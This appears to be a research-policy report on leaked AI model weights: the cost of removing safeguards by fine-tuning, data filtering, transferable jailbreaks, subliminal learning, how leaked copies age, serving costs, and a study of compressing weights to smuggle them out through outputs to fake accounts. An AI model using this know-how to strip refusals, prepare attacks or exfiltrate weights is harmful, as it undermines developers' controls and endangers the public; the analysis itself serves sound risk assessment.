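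Researchers test such a defence by fine-tuning the defended model as an attacker would, then measuring how much harmful behaviour returns and how much general ability remains. The fine-tuning runs for a number of steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case test of an open-weight model.

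The results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. Hossain and colleagues note that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, while other teams break the same defences in a few hundred. To compare the methods fairly, they applied seven defences to each of three models with 8 billion weights. Four of the seven made almost no difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B under deliberate attack. Two others cut both Llama models' accuracy on a general test from around 40% to under 10%, and the damaged models still gave harmful answers after an attack. The last, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness score of one model from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

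The defences looked better against a weak attacker. When Hossain and colleagues allowed at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, a carefully tuned version of one defence cut the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. A developer can impose similar limits on customers who fine-tune a model through its API, because it can inspect their data and limit the training, but nobody can impose them on a person with their own copy.

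Defences that teach a finished model to suppress knowledge can fail even without a deliberate attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology undid it.

#### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues had more success by filtering the data before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter of their two filters removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pre-training data. Models trained on the filtered data did badly on questions about weapons-related biology, scoring no better than chance in one format, but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

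The team then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that filtering had removed. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added afterwards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either. On this evidence, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available.

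The filtered models were still cheap to attack. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Maiwald and colleagues read this as the total for all four runs, or about $50 per run. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at about $200, which is roughly the price of one run if each took 17 hours. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues treat that much training as enough to undo the filter. In either case, an attacker with a few hundred dollars could train for longer.

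Both prices assume the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a language model. For some dangerous subjects, collecting the data might be the harder part. Someone who has a good collection of texts on the subject could also skip the training and let the model search them.

How fast the cost of undoing a filter grows with a model's size is uncertain. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, each step costs more in a larger model, but nobody can yet predict how many steps the largest models would need. Maiwald and colleagues have since measured the trend in protein models, where a 20-fold increase in size, from 150 million to 3 billion weights, raised the cost at least 30-fold. If undoing a filter still cost about 0.4% as much as the original training, the bill for a language model that took $100 million to train would be about $400,000. That would deter most individuals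 but few companies or states. The figure is only an illustration, because it extrapolates from small protein models to language models hundreds of times larger.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data works best when developers remove a whole field of science, and works poorly against general tendencies such as rudeness or against very narrow topics. Reducing the data on a subject without removing it all may have no effect. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that halving.

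Cybersecurity is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot has tried filtering out cybersecurity data at full scale. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed it from K3.1 Pro's training corpus and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. If Maier is right that K3.1 Pro uses K3's base model, this filtering could not remove anything the base had already learned. Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking.

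In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data and also, at intervals during pre-training, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. Fine-tuning a model of 1 billion weights to match an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat damaged the model's other knowledge, though less so in larger models. If the same ratio held for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the cost of fine-tuning would rise from $50 to about $1,000, which would deter casual users but few others.

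Combining defences helps against some attacks. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking to their filtered models made them fail even when given the right abstract, which filtering alone could not do. But fine-tuning the model and also supplying the abstract defeated every combination they tested.

Developers of closed models have less reason to use these methods. Filtering out virology makes a model less useful to vaccine researchers, who may be paying customers, and a developer that expects to keep its weights secret has other ways to control dangerous requests. Maiwald and colleagues mention a compromise in which the developer confines the risky knowledge to a small part of the weights and deletes that part from the version for general users. This helps after a leak only if the thief takes the reduced version.

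### Whether a leaked copy weakens its successors

A leaked copy may help people attack the developer's later models. Someone who has the copy can test inputs against its refusals, unmonitored and as many times as they like, then try the ones that work on a later model through the developer's ordinary service.

Weaknesses can carry over between models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed adversarial inputs using open-weight models, mainly Vicuna, and found that many also worked on commercial models whose weights they did not have. The inputs worked much more often on GPT-3.5 than on Anthropic's Claude 2. One explanation the researchers suggest is that Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which made it more similar to GPT-3.5.

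If attacks transfer between models because the models resemble each other, a leaked predecessor should be more useful for preparing attacks on its successor than any model available to Zou and colleagues. The two may even share many weights, as Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro appear to. This is an inference, because Zou and colleagues did not compare attacks prepared on a model's predecessor with attacks prepared on an unrelated model. Today's models also have stronger defences than those of 2023. The developer has the old weights too and can search them for the same weaknesses. Because it controls the service, it can also block attacks that work and close the attackers' accounts.

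In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, which didn't mention owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Harmful tendencies were passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were not built on the same base model.

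The finding suggests that a leak could contaminate later models. Outsiders could fine-tune a leaked copy until it behaves badly, then fill the web with its output. If the developer collected this text as training data for a successor built on the same base, the successor could pick up some of the bad behaviour, even though the text looks harmless. Nobody has shown this happening. In the experiments, the students trained only on the teacher's output, while in a real training run such text would be mixed with trillions of other tokens. A developer that starts its successor from fresh weights would probably avoid the problem.

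The same effect might help people who distil from the successor. If the successor shares a base with the leaked model, a copy of the leaked model would be the ideal student and might learn more from each answer than an unrelated model could. Cloud and colleagues mainly studied preferences and tendencies in language models, so it is unclear whether advanced abilities would transfer as easily.

### What outsiders can undo, and at what cost

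When model weights leak, the developer first loses control over how the copy behaves, which whoever has the weights can remove with almost no resources. Matching the developer's general progress is the last step and takes resources close to the developer's own.

| What protects the developer | What it takes to overcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The copy refuses harmful requests | A few dozen examples and a little computing | Hossain and colleagues; Wallace and colleagues |
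| The copy's facts are out of date | A search tool, with no training | O'Brien and colleagues |
| The developer filtered dangerous knowledge out | $50–$200 for small models, perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars for large ones | Maiwald and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues |
| The copy lacks a complex skill | Possibly millions of dollars and an expert team, with no guarantee of success | Wallace and colleagues |
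| The developer's newer models are better all round | About $10 million in computing for one round of continued pretraining, plus data, staff and methods | Moonshot AI |

Fine-tuning therefore removes the developer's protection against misuse much sooner than its protection against competitors. For misuse, the abilities the model already had when it leaked matter most. Outsiders need only the cheapest modification in the table to use a dangerous ability the model already had, but they may have to pay for the most uncertain one to add an ability it lacked.

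These costs are also a weaker barrier than they seem, because after a public leak only one person has to pay them. Someone who spends $400,000 to restore filtered knowledge can post the result for everyone else to use for free. After a private theft, the thieves have to do the work themselves, but a group able to steal a leading model can probably afford it. Built-in defences help most before someone able to remove them takes an interest, and against thieves who got the weights by luck or while committing another crime.

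Even if continued pretraining succeeds, competitors can improve a leaked model only as far as their own abilities allow, and the developer may meanwhile have started on its next model with better methods. To keep up, competitors would have to repeat the expense with each new generation, which would amount to running their own AI laboratory.

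## How fast a fixed model falls behind

Few people who download a leaked model can afford to keep retraining it, so most copies stay as they were on the day of the leak. These copies fall in rank as developers release better models, lose market value as other models offer the same ability for less money, and become less accurate as the world changes after their training data ends.

A leaked model loses rank and market value relative to other models as they improve. Its knowledge also becomes outdated, because it gives the same answers as before even though events have made some of them wrong. But it doesn't decline in absolute terms, meaning that it doesn't get worse at tasks it could once do, since stored weights don't wear out. The snapshot argument relies entirely on relative decline, because it assumes that a model's worth depends on how it compares with the best models of the day.

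### Months behind the best models

The most useful measure of how quickly a leaked model falls behind is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, because after that anyone can get the same ability legally and for free. The research organisation Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the average lag for January to May 2026.

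For each day in the period, they took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly ahead of it. The lag for that day was the time since that date. To decide what counted as clearly ahead, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model beat the closed one in at least 5% of resamples, they treated it as having caught up.

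This rule favours open models. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The true lag may be even longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

Open-weight models caught up with OpenAI's closed model o3 after about three months or about nine, depending on how strict the comparison is. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and its ECI score is 147.3. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 that July, close enough that the difference may be noise. DeepSeek-V3.2 was still slightly below o3 in December, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026 with 148.2.

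In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

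There is no clear sign that the gap is about to close. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a single index's trend line and projected, half in jest, that the gap would reach zero on the date in its title. The post warned that one benchmark gives an incomplete picture. Raschka measured a gap of three months on that date.

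The lag also varies by skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

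In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) used Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability and found a slightly longer lag for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on photographs of furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the research group METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

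| Ability | Date of estimate | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule | Edwards and Emberson |
| General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Completing long tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
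| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |

If a model leaks on the day of its release, people with the leaked copy can therefore expect it to be better than the free alternatives for roughly three to seven months. A later leak shortens that period by the time since release. With a lag of four months, a model that leaks three months after release has one month left, while one stolen two months before release has six. This period is much like L in Felten's formula for discs, so the six months assumed there was a reasonable guess.

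An exceptional model stays ahead longer than the average suggests. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability when it appeared in April 2026. But free models reached that level fairly soon. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks about five months after Mythos 5's June release, even though Moonshot had reportedly removed hacking material from its model's training data.

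### A copy of o3, eighteen months later

Models appear to age much faster on some benchmarks. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle requires the solver to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. When Chollet and colleagues introduced the test in May 2025, o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

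If someone had copied o3 in May 2025 and left it unchanged, the best model 18 months later would solve about 32 times as many of these puzzles as the copy. The copy's score relative to the best model would have halved five times, or once every 3.6 months on average.

This half-life depends on the test, and other tests give quite different figures. On Epoch AI's furniture test, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. By the same calculation, a model at the lower score would lose half its relative standing every 6.6 months. The calculation does not work on the ECI, because that scale has no natural zero. On the ECI, o3 has 147 points and GPT-5.5, released a year later, has 158, but this does not mean that o3 kept 93% of its value.

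ARC-AGI-2 also measures differences between models well only for a limited time. In May 2025 it was so hard that o3's score of 3% hardly separated it from much weaker models. Now the best model has nearly reached the maximum, so even a far better successor could score only four points higher, and the copy of o3 would appear to have stopped falling behind. The apparent half-life was shortest between these two periods, when the test could measure large differences.

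A score of 3% on these puzzles also doesn't measure what o3 was worth to a buyer. People used it for programming, research and writing, and its rank in each fell at a different rate. Free models had matched its general score by January 2026 at the latest, so most of the later rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores did not affect whether a copy of o3 was better than what anyone could download.

### Falling prices and free substitutes

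A model can lose market value even if no other model outperforms it, because someone else may sell the same performance for less. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast this happens. They multiplied the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. This gives the price of completing the whole benchmark, which matters because many newer models cost less per token but use far more tokens to reason.

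They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Performance is the benchmark score, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how price changes over time for models that perform equally well. The main analysis excluded any model that was both more expensive and worse than an earlier one, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

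The price of a given level of performance on science and mathematics questions fell by a factor of five to ten each year. It fell much faster for the best models than for the weakest. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data on software engineering to tell whether there was any improvement.

Epoch AI reports faster declines, between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to counting the extra tokens that newer models use, and partly to starting after the market's earliest period. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Du also gives slower rates for the economy and middle tiers of the market. Those rates measure only the price of a token, so they don't account for improvements in model performance.

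| What buyers get | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the highest-scoring group on science questions (Gundlach and colleagues) | 31-fold | 2.4 months |
| Performance of the lowest-scoring group on the same questions (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 2.3 months |
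| A token from an economy model (Du) | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| A token from a mid-tier model (Du) | 1.6-fold | 19 months |

A thief who sells access to a stolen model has to compete with these prices. Cheaper chips lower the thief's costs too, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut prices about threefold a year. Part of that gain comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, and the thief doesn't have those models.

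AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures reflect advertised prices, which may include a profit margin, so a thief might run a copy of Opus for less than Anthropic charges, but it would still be hard to match DeepSeek's $0.28.

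Open-weight models cap the commercial value of a leak. Nobody has reason to pay more for a leaked copy than its advantage over the best free model is worth, and that advantage lasts only until a free model matches it. When the two are equally capable, the free model is usually the better choice, because a company can use it openly, rent it from many hosts and get help from other users. Home users benefit too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

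For routine work, the advantage may disappear sooner. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A company that doesn't need the best closed model wouldn't need a stolen copy of it either.

A leaked model's advantage over open models may last longer for difficult work than benchmarks suggest. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, by Raschka's measure, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work. The paper describes GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 as the first open models capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. A leading closed model leaked in early 2025 might therefore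 have kept a practical advantage for over a year.

The cap also depends on whether companies keep publishing strong models. Mozilla notes that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If the leading Chinese developers kept their next models private, a leaked model would stay ahead of the free alternatives for longer, so stealing one would become more attractive.

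### Knowledge that stops at a date

A language model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data. *TiEBe* (2025) tested models on notable world events. Their accuracy was roughly stable for events from 2015 to 2022, then dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, when most of their training data ended. Most of the models also declined to answer far more often about these later events, which is safer for the user than a confident mistake.

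A leaked copy answers questions about the years before its cutoff as well as it ever did, unless the facts have since changed. Its overall accuracy declines unevenly, depending on how many questions concern later events, so a lawyer who needs current rules will notice the decline sooner than a novelist.

Reasoning ability might also go out of date if models partly rely on having seen similar problems before, but *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) is only weak evidence of this. It compared nine models on puzzles that people posted online at different times. All nine did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 percentage points. But the newer puzzles may simply be harder, because scores also dropped for the three models with training data up to June 2026, and the newest puzzles were not posted after their training cutoffs. Those three dropped by 6, 16 and 24 points,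 compared with 8 to 18 for the other six.

A search tool can supply facts that a leaked model lacks, and much dangerous knowledge is old. A textbook account of how a virus spreads remains useful for decades. Software changes much faster, but an attacker can give the model the current code of the program they want to attack.

### Abilities that remain and safeguards that do not improve

A leaked copy's commercial advantage at a task depends on how much better it is than the best free model, so the advantage shrinks every time someone releases a better free model. Its usefulness for harm depends on whether it has the minimum ability that a particular harmful use requires. Better models don't reduce the copy's ability, and they raise that minimum only if people use them to improve defences.

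Many harmful uses have a low T. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented. A fraudster needs messages that convince enough victims, and a person making abusive images of a classmate needs a recognisable face. Neither gains much from the latest model, so a leaked copy that is good enough for them today will still be good enough in five years.

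An old copy's usable ability can even rise as computing gets cheaper, because its holder can afford to let it work on a problem for longer. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that rated models by how long human experts would need for the hacking tasks the models could complete. With a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex completed tasks that would take experts about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens and the same weights, that rose to 10.5 hours.

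The developer can correct safeguards only in the models it serves. The leaked copy's safeguards stay as they were unless someone removes them, so a way around them that works today will work indefinitely. A successor model may be much safer, but that doesn't protect the public from people who use the leaked copy.

Holders of leaked weights may not even need to remove the model's refusals. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by trying a few more times. Better safeguards on served models can also give someone with harmful aims more reason to settle for an older, weaker copy that no one supervises, at least until a free model offers the same.

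When a free model matches the leaked one, the leak stops adding much to the danger because everyone now has access to the same ability. The leaked model does not become safe after this open-weight lag; the leak has just brought that access forward by some months. AISI describes those months as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Defenders lose that head start if a model leaks on the day of its release.

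### Whether defences keep up

However, T can rise. If defenders improve faster than holders of the leaked copy find new uses for it, the model becomes less dangerous even though it can still do everything it could before.

This reply is strongest for software, because defenders with newer models can fix the flaws that an unchanged copy would find and send the fixes to millions of computers over the internet. They can also check new software before releasing it. Over time, the copy should run out of easy targets in well-maintained software.

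Events in 2026 partly tested this idea. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert later disagreed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), repeating an argument from a few weeks earlier that publishing Mythos Preview's weights in April would have accelerated cyberattacks without changing them fundamentally. As evidence, Lambert cited GLM-5.3. According to Lambert, it had reached a similar level and had been freely available for over a month with little visible effect.

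Lambert wrote the second article after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". Security teams were strained but producing fixes, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working. Lambert still stood by most of the argument, but admitted being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

The comparison with GLM-5.3 is less reassuring than it looks because, by the time that model came out, a group of companies had spent months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of that work was done. The episode supports the view that defences can catch up if defenders get a head start, which a leak would take away.

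Defenders also have to deliver their fixes quickly. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examines the period between the publication of a security fix in Firefox's code and its arrival on users' computers. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert notes that an attacker with a working exploit must still get victims to visit a malicious website. But many devices receive updates late or never, so an old copy of a model stays useful for attacking them.

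The reply is much weaker for biological harm, because a software update can't protect people from a pathogen. Scientists have to develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and get it to people, which takes months at best, and they can rarely start before they know what the pathogen is. Governments can make an attack harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA, or limit its damage by detecting outbreaks earlier. Those measures would help against any attacker, with or without a leaked model, but they take years to build and need many countries to cooperate.

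It is uncertain how many current models are above T for biology. Bengio and colleagues report that developers' tests could not rule out that the models give novices meaningful help, but this doesn't show that they do. If a leaked model does give such help, an equally capable free model only increases the number of people who could get it.

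## What it takes to run and maintain a leaked model

Anyone with a leaked copy must pay to run it, and Banerjee expects this cost to stop a thief from competing with the developer on price. The cost depends heavily on how many people the thief means to serve.

### The hardware for one copy of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a good example because anyone can download it and several companies have published what they needed to run it. Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. Most of these belong to 896 groups called experts, and the model uses 16 experts for each token. The announcement leaves out how many weights are active at once, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* cites a figure of 104 billion from Moonshot's model card, and NVIDIA lists the same number.

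At 4 bits per weight, the file should take up

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes

The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per weight and each block of 32 weights also stores a shared scaling factor. All of it has to fit in the chips' memory, since the next token may use any of the experts. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has 1.54 terabytes of memory, which is slightly too little. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, an account by the self-funded hosting company Umans, puts the minimum at two such servers, or one server with eight of the newer B300 chips.

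*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median rents for November 2026 of $7.99 an hour for a B200 and $9.32 for a B300. At those rates, the B300 server costs about $75 an hour, or $54,000 a month, and the two B200 servers cost $128 an hour. The B300 server is also faster, since Umans got three times as much output from each B300 as from each B200.

Older chips work too, but slowly. In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the cloud company Hyperstack spread the model over 32 H100 chips at $64 an hour, a discount rate for machines that the cloud can take back at any time. Setup took about 52 minutes and cost $55, mostly for download time. The model produced 5.8 tokens a second for one user, and 14 a second in total for four. H100s cannot do 4-bit arithmetic directly, and ordinary network cables linked the four machines.

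### Why serving many people is cheaper

Generating each token takes about two operations per active weight, or 208 billion in total. A chip that does a quadrillion operations a second would need 0.2 milliseconds for this. But *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of the free serving program vLLM, reports 111 tokens a second for a single user on eight chips, or 9 milliseconds per token. Most of that time is spent on other work, such as fetching the active weights from memory (at least 52 gigabytes per token) and passing results between chips.

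A server can spread this work by handling many users' requests together in a batch. It fetches a set of weights once and applies them to every token that needs them. A model with many experts needs a very large batch to benefit fully, because different tokens use different experts. If a batch contains B tokens, each expert receives on average

B × 16 ÷ 896 = B ÷ 56

Each expert processes about one token at a time when the model serves 56 users, and about 100 when it serves 5,600. This is one reason large installations suit the model, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more connected chips.

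| Users | Chips | Rent per hour | Tokens per second, all users together | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on older chips | 32 H100 | $64 | 5.8 | $3,100 |
| 1 | 8 B300 | $75 | 111 | $187 |
| 16 | 8 B300 | $75 | 552 | $38 |
| 64 | 16 B300 | $149 | 1,163 | $36 |
| Mass service | Each B300 | $9.32 | 2,000 | $1.30 |

The costs assume that the chips are never idle. They are based on Sarı's rental prices for the B300. The speeds for the two groups come from Umans, and those for the single B300 user and the mass service come from vLLM, which used the closely related GB300 chip. Umans made its test deliberately hard, with prompts of 8,192 tokens that the server had to read from scratch. vLLM's mass-service speed may count users' input as well as the model's output. Part of the drop from $36 to $1.30 therefore comes from these differences in method.

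Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. For requests like those in Umans' test, with 1,000 tokens of output each, input and output together cost about $40 per million output tokens. Sixteen people sharing a rented server would pay almost the same per output token if they kept it busy day and night, but four times as much if they rented it continuously and used it only 40 hours a week. Moonshot's own costs are not public, but a developer with enough customers to fill large batches should have plenty of room to cut its price.

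Developers also have better access to chips. In Sarı's index, only 10% of B300 listings were confirmed to be in stock, though the status of some others was unknown. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes clusters as hard to rent. Customers who reserved B300s paid a median of $5.02 an hour, little more than half the on-demand rate.

Custom software adds to the advantage of scale because a developer can spread the cost of engineers over all its customers. The developer can also choose methods that suit its traffic. For example, a small draft model can generate several tokens that the large model then checks in one pass. vLLM found that this method tripled K3's speed for a single user, but Umans found that it cut a busy server's output by 27%.

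### Independent hosts

However, companies other than K3's developer, Moonshot, already serve the model commercially. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 services, including Moonshot's own. On accuracy tests, they scored between 95% and 101% of the reference result. DeepInfra's *Kimi K3* (2026), a vendor's page that uses Artificial Analysis' measurements, compares nine services in November. All eight outside hosts were at least as fast as Moonshot, and the fastest, Nebius, was nearly five times as fast. Moonshot may be slower simply because it puts more users on each chip, which makes the service cheaper to run.

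Seven of those eight hosts charged exactly what Moonshot charges, perhaps partly because of the model's licence. According to Willison (2026), a company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Almost every cloud platform that resells models is above this limit, according to Interconnected. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of their K3 revenue, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. Most hosts are therefore Moonshot's partners as well as its competitors, and their prices are poor evidence of what an unauthorised host could charge.

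Umans is a better comparison because it had no deal with Moonshot and no advance information. It downloaded the weights on the day of release, had K3 running for customers the same day, and fixed several faults in the serving software. But Umans gives much of the credit to vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that supported K3 from the first day with Moonshot's help. Moonshot showed vLLM's developers the architecture before the release, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes similar work with Moonshot and NVIDIA on a design that broke most of the assumptions in existing serving software. Moonshot also published some of its own infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

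People with a leaked model would not get this help. If its architecture resembled a public model's, they could adapt existing software, as people did with LLaMA. If it was as unusual as K3's, they would have to do work that took engineers from several companies, and the model might run slowly or not at all until they finished.

### Whether compression gets round the cost

A thief might hope to shrink the model to run it on cheaper hardware. The January 2026 compression study by Brown and colleagues reports that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality.

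Before smuggling the weights out, the attacker divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list. The attacker then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds the full-size weights and trains the model further to repair the damage. Brown and colleagues tested this on two small models with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

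| Model | Bits per weight, down from 16 | Reduction in size | Score before | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 times | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14 times | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28 times | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 times | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 11 times | 70.5% | 48.5% |

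The claim of 16-fold compression is based on the 1.15-bit result. The larger model did worse, perhaps because it got only a twentieth as much repair training. The evidence for 100-fold compression is much weaker. Brown and colleagues compressed a 70-billion-weight model 160-fold and found that the rebuilt weights were close to the originals, but they never tested what the rebuilt model could do.

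The compressed file is not practical to run, so the attacker has to unpack it to full size and then needs as much hardware as anyone else. AQLM, an older method, is meant for running models in compressed form, but it cut the 1.5-billion-weight model's score to 50.7% at about 2 bits per weight and to the level of guessing at 1.15 bits. K3 already uses 4 bits for most of its weights, so even compressing it to 2 bits would only about halve the memory it needs.

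Compression makes more difference to the theft itself. In one of the study's scenarios, an attacker hides pieces of a GPT-4-sized model in the text and pictures that a service sends to 200,000 fake accounts. By the study's formula, this takes 118 days without compression and less than four days if the file is 32 times smaller. The 1.5-billion-weight model lost eight points at slightly less compression than that. K3's weights are already stored in 4 bits each, so compressing them to the same number of bits per weight would shrink them only eightfold.

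### Support and surrounding software

A developer's support includes bug fixes, tools, abuse monitoring and new versions. Outsiders can replace some of these much more easily than others.

Many bugs are in the software around a model, where any competent programmer can fix them. A user running *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* found that one serving program failed because of a memory bug and switched to another. Quirks of the model itself are harder to find without the developer's instructions. Moonshot warns that K3's answers may become very unstable if a program does not send the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new message. Hyperstack points out that most standard programs drop that reasoning. Someone with an undocumented leaked copy might see the answers get worse and not know why.

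Agent software, which lets a model edit files and run programs during long tasks, is easy to replace. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's agent software and 67.3% with an independent alternative. On Moonshot's in-house programming test, K3 did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Moonshot's software.

Criminals are better off without abuse monitoring, but a company that offers a leaked model to its own customers or staff would need it, and would have to build filters and review suspicious use itself.

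Outsiders cannot make their own substitutes for the developer's new versions, but switching to a better open-weight model may be cheaper than maintaining the leaked one. Artificial Analysis already marks K3 as deprecated and recommends Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out less than four months after K3.

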